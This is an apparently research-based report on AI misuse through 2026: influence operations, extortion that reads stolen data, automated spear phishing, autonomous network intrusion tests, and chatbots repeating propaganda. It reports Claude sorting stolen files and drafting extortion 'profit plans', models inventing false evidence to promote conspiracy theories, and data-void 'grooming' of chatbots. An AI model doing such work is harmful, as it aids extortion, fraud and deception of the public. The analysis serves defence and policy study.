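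Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, said that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). If he is right, better writing did bring this operation readers, because articles that editors accept reach their outlets' audiences. But one of the invented journalists posted articles in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

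### Planning and staffing

Models also do office work for influence operations. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo. Claude also wrote job descriptions, a dismissal procedure, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep. Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

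Three Iranian state-aligned operators used Claude in a similar way, to write doctrine manuals, design fake personas and compile databases of targets. They also produced organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic says this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That describes how much paperwork the operators produced, but more paperwork does not necessarily make a campaign more effective.

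OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which a model's refusal to help with planning seems to have made little difference. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

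The same user described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Models have therefore not replaced human workers there. Small operators, such as the one person who mass-produced fake news for rural Bangladesh, probably gain more.

### How operations reached an audience

In 2024, Nimmo said that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He said operators without a credible way of putting content in front of people were "going to struggle" (Michigan Public, 2024). The 2026 cases largely support his view.

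Operations that relied on new fake accounts did worst. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two networks that probably originated in China. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In "Tech and Tariffs", they criticised American trade and technology policy. Most of the posts drew little or no response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns One and Two, and notes that OpenAI is not neutral in this debate because it wants to build data centres itself.

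The campaign against Takaichi did no better. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, posts on X that typically got no response, and a meme with 108 views, the most for any of the campaign's posts on the art site Pixiv. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

A Russian content farm that OpenAI called "Fish Food" shows how much the account that posts a message can matter. The network had links to the large pro-Russian channel Rybar. One of its users generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X, each from a different account.

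| Account | Followers | Views of its tweet | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tweet | Over 600,000 | Over 150,000 | About 0.25 |
| Least-viewed tweet | 827 | 57 | About 0.07 |

The less popular account would have needed more than 2,600 tweets with 57 views each to match that one tweet. A model can write 2,600 tweets cheaply, but followers of a small account are unlikely to read them all. The larger account also got more views per follower, possibly because other people reposted its tweet or X recommended it. The tweets were worded slightly differently, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

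Operators without a following can reach readers by placing articles in existing news outlets. The February report describes two operations that failed on social media but succeeded with this method. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine news sites appear to have published some of its articles. "No Bell", which probably originated in Russia, placed articles on African news sites, many under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

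In "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operators used ChatGPT for both articles and batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

Anthropic rated the Central African operation Category Four, higher than any of its other cases described here. The operation reached people through ordinary broadcasting, including Radio Lengo Songo on 98.9 FM. Claude helped to fill the airtime, but the station is years older than the model. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operators also arranged to get their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

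OpenAI gave a Category Five rating to a Russian operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". This was the highest rating in any of these reports, and the first time OpenAI had given it to an operation it had disrupted. The operation ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

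AI does not seem to have been the main reason for this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, but also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk notes that the centre's employees seem to have written much of its published material themselves. OpenAI linked the operation to Politology, which has reportedly taken over influence work once associated with the Wagner Group. Anthropic linked the Central African operator to the same organisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's highest-rated cases may therefore both have relied heavily on experience that predates these models.

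| Operation | Main use of the model | Distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Comments, cartoons | Fake X accounts | One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Comments, images | Fake accounts | Two |
| French agency | Articles | Own fake news sites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Software, profiling, articles | Fake X accounts, own fake news site | Two |
| MEK-linked network | Profiling, impersonation, posts | Own media and accounts | Two |
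| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Own accounts, Telegram channels | Three, lower end |
| "Fish Food" | Posts in several languages | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | Three, top end |
| "Trolling Stone" | Articles, comments | Argentine news sites | Four, low end |
| "No Bell" | Articles, posts | African news sites | Four, low end |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Editing articles, pitches | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
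| Central African radio | Scripts, posts, staff management | FM radio, local news outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports, some forgeries | Press coverage of false stories | Five |

OpenAI concludes from 30 operations over two and a half years that operations tend to reach more people when they place content in real media than when they rely on fake accounts. The ratings alone can't establish this, because the scale puts an operation in Category Four when its content reaches mainstream media. Follower and view counts are better evidence. The fake Facebook pages in "Trolling Stone" typically had a few hundred followers, while one outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million, though a follower count doesn't measure how many people read a particular article.

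The companies also have to decide which outlets count as breakout. The MEK-linked network used television, satellite and shortwave radio belonging to its own political movement, and Anthropic rated it Category Two. The radio operation used a station with Wagner ties and was rated Category Four, partly because other local outlets carried its material. The difference in ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how many people each operation reached.

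### What company reports miss

These cases are not a random sample of influence operations. Anthropic sees an operation while its members are planning and writing but no longer sees it once the content goes live, so it often bans accounts before the operation has had time to find readers. For example, it disrupted the French network before the network could build a genuine audience. Low ratings for such cases do not show what the operations would have achieved with more time.

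The most successful operations may also be the hardest to catch. Suppose 100 operations exist and 20 reach a real audience. If companies detect half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will report 40 failures and two successes, which implies a success rate of under 5% when the true rate is 20%.

Tips from outsiders have the opposite effect, because people are more likely to notice an operation that has already spread. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio operation, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead on "No Bell". Both operations were placed in Category Four. The companies also prefer to report notable cases, which probably leaves out unremarkable failures. So it is unclear whether the reports make AI-assisted propaganda look more or less successful than it is.

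Operators' records are not conclusive evidence of what an operation gained from these models, because staff have an interest in impressing their superiors. Bot Mutiny reports that the "Dark Clark" operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI looked for matching press stories before it accepted that some of the operators' false claims had spread.

Outside researchers can check some of what the companies publish. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, examined the Burke Institute in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. It agreed that the operation's reach was modest but found the infrastructure substantial. It also reports that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute, although the institute's website said it was. OpenAI had found that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the site were copied from elsewhere. A fake institution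 like this can sit unused until an operator needs a credible source to quote, so it may be more valuable than its current audience suggests.

### Swarms and autonomous campaigns

Some researchers think that coordinated groups of AI personas could overcome the distribution problem. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes personas that keep a consistent identity and memory, join real communities and adapt to the replies they get. They would coordinate while writing in different styles, so that a few operators could make a view look widely held. Operators of fake accounts have long tried to do this, but they had to run the accounts by hand or settle for crude repetition.

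These models could save operators a lot of labour. If each persona needs 15 minutes of attention a day, running 1,000 of them takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time workers. If software did most of this work, an operator could spend months building each persona's reputation before using it to spread propaganda. A persona that people had chosen to follow would have an audience, which the accounts in most of these cases lacked.

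The 2026 cases contain parts of such a system. The MEK-linked network used a shared AI agent whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee still approved material, and Anthropic rated the network no higher than Category Two. The Malaysian platform made its fake accounts look real before using them, but it showed no sign of breakout.

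These failures do not refute the argument, because it is not clear that either network could take part convincingly in many communities for months. The unauthorised experiment on Reddit showed that undisclosed AI comments can do well in a forum where people have asked for counterarguments. A swarm would have to do the same among people who have not asked for them, while avoiding the account removals that the Chinese user reported. It would be evidence that swarms were working if new personas gained large genuine followings without help from an existing channel or news outlet. None of the operations in the table did this.

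Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign autonomously. The test had two scenarios, each with 70 success criteria. Without safety training, the model met 59.5% of the criteria in one scenario and 42.1% in the other. With safety training, it met almost none.

These scores measure how much of the work a model can do, and help with the work is also what real operations have gained most from models. The scores do not measure whether anyone would have read or believed the results. A campaign could fail because of a single missing step, such as getting accounts that platforms do not remove. But a human operator could carry out the missing steps, so a model that completes half the criteria could still save a lot of labour.

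The near-zero scores apply only to a model that still has its safety training. The Chinese user whose plan ChatGPT refused also described running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers, where OpenAI and Anthropic cannot refuse requests or ban accounts.

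## How does reading for meaning change attacks on information systems?

AI models let attackers search stolen files for whatever a particular victim would pay most to keep private. This used to take too much work to be worth doing to ordinary people. At least one criminal has used a model to sort stolen data and set ransoms. Another attack exploits how AI tools gather information. Propagandists publish false stories, which chatbots then find and repeat. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated such stories during an American election campaign in October 2026. But chatbots reject most false stories that have been public for a while, and researchers disagree about whether propagandists can influence chatbots on purpose.

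### Many victims or close attention

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that criminals who attack computers for money have had to choose between reaching many victims and studying a few closely. A ransomware gang locks the files on thousands of computers and demands payment to unlock them, usually without knowing what the files contain. A gang that wants to rob a bank may spend months studying it, but nobody spends that long on an ordinary person's laptop, even if it contains something the owner would pay a lot to hide.

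They describe the choice with a simple formula:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting a weakness

Suppose a gang spends $100,000 on breaking into 10,000 computers and makes an average of $50 from each victim. The attack is worth $400,000. If a person read each victim's files and adjusted the demand, the average might rise to $80, but five hours of reading at $20 an hour would cost $100, so the gang would lose $20 per victim even before the cost of breaking in. A model that did the same reading for $5 per victim would let the gang tailor its demands to all 10,000 victims at a profit. It would make $75 from each before the cost of breaking in, and the attack would be worth $650,000.

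Mistakes have little effect on this calculation. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model's output was false, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. The attacker has no reason to care about people threatened over things they never did.

### What a model can find in other people's files

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords and card numbers. Conventional data-leak prevention software found just over 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the extra cost was worthwhile if a password was worth more than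 40 cents to the attacker. People emailed passwords more often in 2001 than they do now, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the number of passwords found.

Other secrets have no recognisable form. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. He discussed groceries and errands with one woman, whom the model took to be his wife, and exchanged flirtatious messages with another about meeting in secret. A keyword search for "affair" would not have found this, and no single email established it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model they tried that could do this reliably.

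The method also worked on other kinds of data. One researcher supplied 540 photos from their own phone. A model that anyone can download described each photo, and Claude summarised the descriptions. Together they identified family members, with their dates of birth and addresses, and found medical information in a scanned invoice. In another test, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, some handwritten, in 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy. Conventional software, which first had to convert the scans to text, found 142.

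The model was also less affected by language than the conventional tool. When the researchers translated 1,000 Enron documents, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of the number it found in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

The cost of each discovery depended heavily on how much there was to find.

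| Material | Amount searched | Found | Total cost | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, passwords | About 500,000 emails | Over 600 | $60 to $100 | 10 to 17 cents |
| Enron emails, relationships | 150 people's mail | One affair | Several thousand dollars | Several thousand dollars |
| Enron phone calls and meetings | 680 recordings, about 23 hours | Three clearly incriminating conversations | Up to $15 | About $5 |
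| Random images from the web | 1,000,000 | 12 with real financial information | About $10,000 | About $830 |

The web images also show the problem with rare targets. The model flagged 210 images as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, a precision of about 6%. Most of the others were stock photos or mock credit cards. A thief who has broken into somebody's computer has a collection to search in which a much larger share of the images are sensitive.

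At 2025 prices, searching employees' mailboxes for affairs cost a few tens of dollars per employee and found one affair in total. That is a poor return unless the victim is rich. But prices were falling quickly. GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. After a similar fall, reading a person's whole mailbox for meaning would cost well under a dollar.

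### Models can now break in as well

Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so they expected ordinary criminals to gain much more than well-resourced attackers such as intelligence services. But they found that a model could spot simple flaws in programs too obscure for anyone to have checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported problems in 54 of 200 little-used browser extensions, and 19 were real.

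The assumption about experts no longer holds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The designers had not planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and no model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April.

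AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network during the test, so an alert company would be harder to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on real software and hardware, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the most difficult category, though Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol.

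This strengthens the original argument. Carlini and colleagues focused mainly on attackers earning more from each victim. If models also make break-ins cheaper, the last term of the formula shrinks, and attackers can afford to target smaller victims. Groups that concentrate on a single valuable target also benefit.

### Ransoms based on what the thief has read

A criminal was doing something similar within months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person who used Claude to break into networks and, in about a month, steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not lock any files.

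Claude sorted the stolen data by how it could make money and analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The notes included the victim's own financial figures and number of employees, and threats based on the regulations of its industry. A defence contractor, for example, has reason to fear export control agencies. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared options such as extorting the organisation, selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files. One option in a simulated example from Anthropic was to threaten major donors with disclosure of their gifts.

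This is tailoring by semantic content, since the model had to work out what each file would mean to its owner. But the targets were 17 organisations, whereas Carlini and colleagues had in mind thousands of ordinary people. Demands this large might have covered the cost of a human analyst. The model let one person do the work of a team, as in many of the surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid, so it is unclear whether the tailored notes worked better than standard ones would have.

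Later cases are larger but provide less evidence about reading for meaning. In September 2026 Anthropic described criminals it suspected of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology company and put the material on a public website to force the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and reached the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But such thieves usually target customer databases directly. Card and identity numbers are valuable whoever they belong to, and thieves can threaten to leak everything without reading it.

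Spies have more use for a model that can read, because they want particular information. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic linked to state espionage used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and the WhatsApp conversations of former Ukrainian officials. It also used stolen hotel guest records and data from guests' devices to choose its next targets, especially officials and drone manufacturers connected with Ukraine. Anthropic does not describe how the AI organised the data or what it missed.

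Attacks that use AI seem to have become more common only recently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in them since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This is consistent with its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), in which the agency expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

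### Phishing emails written for one person

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing a password or opening something harmful. Most phishing emails are generic, but spear phishing uses facts about the recipient. Criminals used to reserve it for valuable targets because somebody had to look up those facts.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model could research people and write phishing emails to them. They sent test emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked the link. Their software searched for public information about each person and then wrote the email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

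| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The AI did as well as the experts, but each group had only about 25 people. At that size, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so one could have been considerably better than the other. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the generic emails may also have been worse written. To measure that effect, researchers would need the same model to write an equally polished email without personal facts.

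Tailoring may well matter more in phishing than in politics, where experiments found that it adds little. A political argument can persuade people without being tailored to them, but a phishing email looks more genuine when it mentions a conference the recipient attended, a detail that a generic message would lack.

Real attacks provide less evidence. The Russian-speaking group used AI to research and set up the websites behind its phishing emails, send the messages and watch for people who fell for them. One of its phishing campaigns gave it access to mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Anthropic does not give the number of emails sent, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or compare it with the group's earlier work. Carlini and colleagues expect that harmful software will also read a victim's messages and write to the victim's contacts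 in the same style, though they did not build such software.

### Protecting data from a thief who can read

Defenders can reduce either the number of victims or the profit from each, and ordinary security reduces the number of victims. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after AISI's result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Attackers are mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses, so this advice should stop many of them, though it gives organisations less time to act.

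Backups are a good defence against a gang that locks files, but they don't help against one that threatens to publish them. Organisations can reduce an attacker's profit per victim by keeping less data. A thief cannot publish a deleted email, provided no copy survives. Encrypting the most sensitive files separately also helps, as long as the thief doesn't obtain the key. Paying a ransom is a weaker protection, because the victim cannot check that the thief has destroyed every copy.

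Defenders can also search for exposed information before attackers do. The conventional software in the Enron test was itself a security product, and a company could run the AI model from that test on its own mail. For $60 to $100, Enron could have found over 600 exposed passwords and changed them. Defenders have one advantage, because they can search their files at any time, while a thief has to steal them first. But the company would have to give a model access to every private message, which employees may reasonably resent.

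Models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms, including some that people had thought harmless. Passkeys and other sign-in methods that work only on the genuine website limit the damage when somebody believes a fake email, but they don't stop every trick. The Russian-speaking group abused a legitimate sign-in process, so administrators also need to switch off sign-in methods that their staff don't use.

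Attackers may still have an advantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is probably because companies cannot let AI agents experiment on systems their customers depend on, while attackers have little reason to worry about breaking them.

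### The fake video of James Talarico

An attacker can also influence people by getting an AI tool to repeat a false claim, without breaking into anything. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next day Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real person whose name was used had said he was not the man in the video.

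Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that often fakes whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Three of them, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini and AI Overview, repeated the invented accusation. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the American intelligence centre on foreign influence, describes the test in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

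Brandt argues that a chatbot gives such a story the authority of an answer and helps it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first claim is plausible because many people who get a direct answer may not look at the sources. The second is harder to accept without figures. The video had 850,000 views, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked a chatbot about it in those 24 hours. Many of those who asked had probably already seen the video, and the chatbot's answer mattered to them because it failed as a check on a story they doubted.

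### Do propagandists aim at chatbots?

Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 wanted to influence chatbots or only benefited from them. NewsGuard has argued since 2025 that some Russian operators deliberately try to influence them. In a March 2025 report, it said chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was publishing in bulk so that its stories would end up in models' training data or in the search results that chatbots consult. Researchers call this "grooming" the models.

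A rival explanation is that chatbots cite propaganda because they find nothing better, whether or not its publishers intended it for chatbots. A subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing is called a "data void". Anyone who asks about it gets whatever is available, and so does a chatbot that searches the web.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test of the two explanations. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda websites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the citation to support a false claim. All or nearly all of the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and questions about widely debunked claims produced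 almost none. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the results better than grooming did.

They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation. But the choice of questions alone can't account for the difference. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among them, the rate would have been 13%, well below 33%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the tests, such as the chatbots included, the dates and the criteria for repeating a claim.

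| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | 57 on stories from fake local news sites | 10 | 32% repeated the falsehood |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Several | 33% repeated the falsehood |
| Data void study, April 2025 | 13, broad and narrow | 4 | 5% supported the falsehood |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 on recent state propaganda | 6 | About 25% did not clearly debunk it |

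The 2024 figures come from Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The last row uses the strictest standard because NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, so the table does not show that chatbots got worse after 2025.

The two explanations are less opposed than they seem. The researchers expected grooming to produce Pravda citations on all kinds of subjects. But a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, where a few pages can dominate the results. This would concentrate the citations on obscure subjects, as the researchers found. They acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose. The Talarico video created one, whether or not its makers meant to, because no reliable source had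 written about an accusation that did not exist the day before.

There is also some evidence that a government can influence AI models through the volume of media it controls. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. These governments control their media mainly to influence their own citizens, so the effect on chatbots may be a by-product.

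### How chatbots compare with ordinary search

Chatbots would be a new danger only if they did worse than the search engines people would otherwise use. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the question.

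On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. By NPR's measure, ordinary search results left a story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more than half the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. They are, but people are most likely to ask them just after a false story has spread.

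Timing probably explains much of the contrast with the Talarico case. NPR asked about stories from the previous seven months, so reliable sources had had time to respond to many of them. NewsGuard asked about Talarico within a day. A chatbot could do well in a test like NPR's and still fail in the hours when voters are most likely to ask. But rebuttals do not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections.

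### Protecting the answers

Companies could make their tools warn users when they find few reliable sources, as Brandt recommends. The data void study suggests that search engines pass such warnings on to the chatbots that use them. The warnings need to come at the start of the answer. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story involving Ukrainian soldiers in France, the chatbot presented the story as a magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

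A company can also have its tool decline to answer. After NPR shared the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This works only after somebody has reported a question, so it doesn't help with a story that appeared this morning. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections, a month before their tools repeated the claim about Talarico.

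It would be better to answer that an accusation against a candidate is unconfirmed, and to say who published it, than to withhold it until several independent news organisations have reported it. Many true accusations begin with one witness and one small outlet, so waiting would protect guilty politicians as well as innocent ones, at least for a few days. In the Talarico case, that answer would have been accurate even before anyone had exposed the video.

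Journalists and fact-checkers can fill the void themselves. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and his colleagues also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once it has been trained on them. Training takes time, so in the first hours a correction can help only if the chatbot finds it by searching.

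Readers can partly protect themselves. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. Checking the sources is still necessary. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. In the Talarico case, anyone who had opened the links would have found nothing about the accusation.

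## How do AI developers separate misuse from legitimate use?

Developers can rarely tell from one request what a user intends, so they also watch what an account does over time and restrict some of what a model will write for all users. These measures catch many careless operators but have no effect on models that people run on their own computers. Companies also disagree about whether persuasion is one of the severe risks that could delay a model's release.

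### Why the request does not reveal the purpose

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic exposed a Kenya-based operator that used a single template to promote retail brands and to fake grassroots politics. A request for 20 cheerful posts looks like ordinary marketing whether it names a supermarket or a politician. The political posts become an influence operation when they appear under the names of people who do not exist, which happens outside the model's input.

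Editing is just as hard to judge. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users did newsroom work for Russian state media. One user turned Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish articles for Sputnik en Español. Another wrote captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for a state broadcaster, and at least some of that text went on air. Any editor might ask for the same work, and a model that refused to translate or shorten news could not help honest journalists do it. The deception came from the outlets, which repeated one another's stories so that a Russian claim seemed independently confirmed.

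### The same model can spread or correct a false belief

If developers removed a model's ability to persuade, they would also lose its beneficial uses, which depend on the same ability as the harmful ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

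In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size could be due to chance. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had about the same effect (11.9 points up, 12.9 down). It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to, so the safeguards rarely stopped the request and were hardly tested as a barrier to persuasion.

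In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they removed that instruction, told four newer models they could invent evidence, and left the models' own safeguards on. The table shows what happened when the researchers asked each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
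|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in 15.6%, so people believed the theory less afterward. Costello and colleagues describe this as almost complete refusal, although the model still complied about one time in five. Among the other new models, Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude but raised belief less. That fits the earlier evidence that lies are no more persuasive than true statements.

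People did not seem to notice when a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against one, and their trust in AI rose slightly more when the model promoted a theory than when it debunked one. So developers can't rely on complaints or low ratings to find chatbots that mislead people.

On some measures, debunking the theory had a larger effect than promoting it. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the other group. In the fourth, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by 8.8 points at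 most, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

Corrections also worked. After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants got the correction immediately, and a propagandist would not admit to deceiving them. Anyone who wanted to correct a propagandist's claims would first have to find the people who had heard them.

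The debunking results are evidence of a beneficial use. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments that used models to address scepticism about climate change and vaccines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories about events that are still developing. These are probably harder to debunk, because a model has less reliable evidence to cite in the first hours. Other beneficial uses in the research so far include raising money for charity, finding exposed passwords and recognising phishing emails. A rule that blocked persuasion or the reading of private files would block these uses too.

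### Usage policies

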